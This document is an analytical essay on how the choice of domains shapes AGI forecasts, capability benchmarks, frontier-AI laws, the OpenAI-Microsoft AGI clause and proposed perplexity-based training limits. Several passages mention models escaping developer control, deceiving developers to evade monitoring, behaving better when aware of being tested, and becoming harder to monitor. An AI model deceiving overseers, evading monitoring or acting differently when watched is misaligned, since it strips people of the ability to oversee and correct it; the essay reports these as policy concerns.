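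| Domain | Test | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| Learning unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Using a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Work in a command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Expert questions, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% |
| Passing as human in conversation | Imitation game | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
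| Originating something its designers cannot explain | Lovelace Test | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Office work | GDPval | None from OpenAI |

The percentages aren't comparable because the tests differ in difficulty, but the missing results matter more. EconoTimes notes that without a GDPval score, it was unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition, which is about economically valuable work. The AGI Society also lists tests of robots and self-driving cars, but the scores it gives for Astra all come from computer tasks.

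A list containing only mathematics would support Huang's claim. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, Astra had nearly full marks and Epoch declared the tier saturated. If AGI were defined by such problems, it would have gone from distant to achieved in that time. It would still not have been achieved if the definition required reliable office work, since even later models failed Hong's test of work at Epoch.

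The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different ways of running the same model. The benchmark puts a system into abstract games without explaining the rules or the goal. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the gap depends on the model's reasoning effort. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6 percent in the standard setup and 98.4 percent in the other. The lower scores therefore reflect, in large part, how well the model plays without access to its earlier reasoning.

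ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, which is impressive evidence of efficiency within the games. ARC Prize still cautions that saturating the benchmark does not prove AGI. One reason might be that the action count doesn't include what the model read in training. Musser quotes the AGI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less. By that standard, Astra's efficiency in the games is weak evidence of true intelligence.

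Critics can switch lists too. Hours after Huang's post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that it contained "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but now cited ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, some of which seem closer to superintelligence. Completing eight of the ten would count as strong evidence of generality. Marcus could reasonably prefer the tasks from the bet, which is older than the definition, but switching to them changes the date at which AI would count as AGI.

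Different lists of domains may not explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Huxiu recounts that within ten days of Brockman's remark, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put progress at 80 percent. All three work for OpenAI, which has published a definition of AGI. They may have had different domains in mind or judged the same evidence differently. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training in the same organisation often disagree about timelines even when they use the same definition.

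### Legg's and Hassabis's standards

Two founders of Google DeepMind have used different standards in their forecasts. One of them, Shane Legg, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people typically can. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

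Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029.

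Legg's and Hassabis's lists both cover roughly the whole of human cognition. They differ mainly in whom AI must match, a typical person for Legg and Einstein for Hassabis. The two forecasts are only about one or two years apart, although one would expect AI to match Einstein much later than it matches a typical person.

### Whether fast progress makes the list unimportant

Those forecasts are close together, which suggests an objection to much of the argument so far. If AI improves quickly enough in every domain, even a large gap in ability closes within a few years, so the choice of list hardly affects the date.

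Time horizons allow a rough test. If one domain is behind another by a factor of G, and its horizon doubles every D months, it will reach the leader's present level after

delay = D × log₂ G.

| Gap between domains | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 1.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 times | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 11.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 years | 5.8 years | 16.6 years |

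The first column is the recent rate on METR's tasks, the second is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, and the third is the rate for self-driving. At the fastest rate, a thousandfold gap takes only three years to close.

Computer use supports the objection. In 2025, METR estimated that it was about two years behind software. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 72.6 percent on a newer version of one of the benchmarks METR had used. Catching up may also be easier in domains where AI can only do short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's software tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true in other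 domains, one where AI can only do tasks of a few minutes could advance quickly at first.

The objection fails if the lagging domains also improve more slowly, and some evidence suggests they do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models in these fields by rewarding correct answers automatically, and Epoch AI warns that other fields may not have sped up. Growth on METR's tasks is now about tenfold a year, but the essay *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that even this will slow once this kind of training takes up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figures showed no sign of a slowdown.

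Judgment is the clearest example of a domain where AI lags. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One set of results isn't enough to measure how fast AI is improving at such tasks. Naam, however, finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR-based projections implied. Four months is short, but if the difference persists, the gap between test tasks and everyday research will widen.

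The choice of domains affects forecasts least where a computer can check the work, and most where the work requires judgment or physical labour. Adding another kind of programming to a definition of AGI might delay the forecast date by months, while adding cheap robots that can do a plumber's job could delay it by decades, unless AI speeds up robotics as much as it has sped up software.

Even a delay of two years can matter for risk if a dangerous skill such as hacking arrives before the broader milestone.

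## What happens when a list of domains triggers a rule

When a capability definition enters a law or a contract, its domain list helps determine who has to act and when. Three laws now apply, or soon will, to developers of the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three aim to prevent very large harms, but they differ on whether manipulating people is one of them.

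### The harms each law covers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

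SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by the size of the harm. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few listed ways, so a harm of that size outside the list doesn't count.

New York's legislature passed a bill with a different list in June 2025. Its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and it covered almost any serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, which names only four crimes.

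| Harm | EU code of practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Named, including help for human attackers | Attacks the model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Named | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Other crimes by the model | Not listed separately | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
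| Manipulation of the public | Named | Not named |
| Unlisted harms | Developers must look for them | Not covered |
| Minimum size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |

In the row on cyberattacks, the American wording does not cover attacks in which a person supervises the model. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack falls outside that wording, however much the model helped, but the EU code covers it.

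A company that operates in all these places has to cover every harm on any of the lists. OpenAI does this in its Frontier Governance Framework, which combines the EU's four headings with California's four crimes and minimum size of harm.

### A persuasive model under each law

A hypothetical model can talk most people into almost anything but is poor at biology and hacking. Its developer earns more than $500 million a year and trained it with enough computing power for all three laws to apply.

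Under the EU code, a developer must assess the risk of manipulation before putting a model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable by criteria the developer set in advance, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The code calls for measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks, and OpenAI has not yet defined these tiers for manipulation.

In California, the same developer has to publish a safety framework and, when it releases the model, summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. It could truthfully report low risks from weapons and cyberattacks without mentioning elections, because a political consultant who used the model to swing a close vote would cause none of the harms the law lists. New York's amended law would give much the same result.

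Some uses of persuasion would still fall under the American laws. California's definition of theft includes theft by false pretences, so a model that ran a fraud on its own could be covered if the losses were large enough. If it took $2,000 from each of a million people, it would take $2 billion in total, but a court would have to decide whether a million separate conversations were a "single incident". A model that used persuasion to escape its developer's control would be covered more clearly. California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

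The American laws therefore cover persuasion mainly when a model uses it to steal or to escape control. Political manipulation falls under other laws, most of which apply to the people who run campaigns rather than the companies that build the models.

### Breadth comes before danger

These lists of harms apply only to models that count as general-purpose. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to test, so in its July 2025 guidelines the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

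This indicator is itself a short list of domains, each a kind of output. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used ten times that much computing power, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

The EU code and California's law both require a model to be general before its dangers count, which matters for biology. A model trained only on DNA might be able to design dangerous viruses but not to write a sentence. It would probably not count as general-purpose, so the EU code would not apply to it, even though biological weapons are on the code's list. California's law has a similar gap, since it covers only models designed for "generality of output". Yet the case for listing dangerous capabilities is that a narrow system can be dangerous too.

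This choice has a practical reason. A general model can acquire several dangerous abilities at once, and its developer may not know which. A company that builds a DNA model at least knows that it is working on biology, and other rules, such as controls on pathogens and laboratories, may apply. But those rules were not written with such models in mind, so this reason only partly justifies the choice.

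### Laws that enforce companies' own lists

SB 53 leaves much of the detail to companies. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. The domains and thresholds a company chooses can therefore become legally binding.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

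| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The study also measures only what companies wrote down, so a company with careful private procedures and a vague public document would score badly. Several companies have revised their frameworks since the study.

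The results on identifying risks are the most relevant to domain lists. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to find previously unidentified risks. Their frameworks focused on fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for detecting a new threat. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. OpenAI's removal of persuasion in 2025 fits that description.

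Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and a promise to consider something is hard to break. When companies can be fined for breaking their own promises, a company that sets a firm threshold in an extra domain takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. The EU code reduces this problem for its four named risks, because a developer that follows it cannot leave one out.

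### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Contracts can also use capability definitions. The best-known example is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI long stated on its website that its board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, as defined in its charter, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, therefore stood to lose access to OpenAI's best models on the day the board announced that the company had achieved AGI.

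In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a different test. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, or about $100 billion. The number came from a cap on investors' returns and was unrelated to mental abilities or kinds of work. Under this test, Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

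The October 2025 announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft gave neither the $100 billion figure nor any other definition of AGI. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would have rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached.

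A panel makes it harder for one side to declare AGI for its own benefit, but the experts would still have needed a list of domains. Some might have asked whether the system could do most paid work and others whether it could learn like a person, and the announcement gave no way to choose between these questions.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement, removing most of the remaining need to decide whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. They therefore did not depend on whether Brockman was right when he said in September that he thought AGI had arrived.

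A date works well for dividing revenue because both companies mainly wanted to know how long the payments would last. Safety rules cannot rely on a date because nobody knows in which year a model will be able to build a biological weapon, so the rule would probably take effect too early or too late.

### Perplexity as a limit

Another way to avoid a list of domains is to measure something that underlies all of them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

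A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its perplexity on a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the three words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss.

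Pachocki argues that models get most of their intelligence from being trained to predict text, and that other methods mainly harness it. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a given limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

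That window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached a log-perplexity of 0.732 by November. At the faster rate, OpenAI would enter the window in about two and a half months and reach its bottom in four.

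There is some evidence that a single number, a model's loss, can track many abilities. Du (2024) compared language models on 12 varied sets of tasks and found that loss predicted performance regardless of the size of the model or its training data. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This supports Pachocki's expectation that new abilities will appear as loss falls. But loss is difficult to use by itself, because somebody had to test the models on the 12 sets of tasks to discover which abilities appeared and when.

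### The choice of text

Perplexity depends on the text a model has to predict. Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. So far, then, a measure proposed as a benchmark for general intelligence is based on how well models predict one company's code.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already warned in *Paloma* against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. They pointed out that any test text is made up of domains, even if nobody lists them, and built a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 domains separately.

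The mix of text can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.7 on code and 2.0 on conversation, and model B has 0.8 on code and 1.6 on conversation. A is better if the test is all code. On an even split of the two, A averages 1.35 and B averages 1.20, so B is better. A stays ahead only if code makes up more than 80 percent of the test. Majumdar's result about mixes of tasks works the same way, but his tasks are visible, while a company can describe its test simply as "held-out text".

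The hypothetical persuasive model's skill might lower its loss on letters, speeches and arguments but hardly affect its loss on code, so a limit based on OpenAI's codebase could miss it entirely. But a leading AI company's code is probably among the most relevant texts available for the automation of AI research. OpenAI's choice of code therefore suits one risk better than another, much as a list of harms would.

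Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and has a loss of 1.2 on it, a model that splits the word in two and predicts it equally well has a loss of 0.6 per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could easily create a shared test text for all the companies. They are probably right, but that body would have to decide how much of the text should be code, medicine or political argument, so the resulting number would still depend on a choice of domains, even if the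 choice were harder to see.

### What perplexity misses

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own figures and a reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. The figures for OpenAI's models, as reported by 凤凰网, show how large the omission is:

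| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over much of that period, the AGI score Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's models roughly doubled.

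Kaplan's next objection is that companies could game a limit based on perplexity while giving up almost nothing. They could change the final stage of training, or train towards a slightly different objective, so that a model predicted text worse but became just as capable after reinforcement learning. Customers would not object, because they do not pay for low perplexity. A company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by making its product worse or lying about the results.

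Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example that a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any word containing a Z. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single "zebra" in the test would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick immediately, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

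Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But this is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of that. Kaplan acknowledges, however, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

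These are strong objections to relying on perplexity alone, but Pachocki's limits would use "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple limit on loss would be helpful, because companies could add restrictions on later training once a standard existed. They are less optimistic about how long it would work by itself. They think today's base models may already be good enough that further training could turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

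Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a broad capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is more complete, but it is also a list of domains. The index consists of benchmarks somebody selected, and the other two additions reflect a judgment that evading oversight and automating research are the most worrying abilities. That judgment may well be correct, but the approach would still leave the persuasive model largely unexamined unless its persuasion showed up in the monitoring tests.

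### Compute thresholds

Measuring the computing power used in training requires no choice of text or tasks, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York apply their laws to models above 10²⁶. If the hypothetical persuasive model had used 5 × 10²⁵, only the EU's rules would apply to it.

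This difference has become important because algorithms have improved so much. 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above that level. Compute is still essential for experiments and for producing training data, but the amount used in one run no longer shows how capable the resulting model will be.

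Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would bring more of today's leading models under the state laws, though not permanently. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better basis for limits because it reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses.

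Compute is still useful for deciding which developers have to run tests. A mistake does modest harm if developers only have to test a model and publish the results. It would do much more harm if crossing the compute threshold meant halting the development of a harmless model.

Legislators have also provided ways to correct the compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as having systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users. California's law requires a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.
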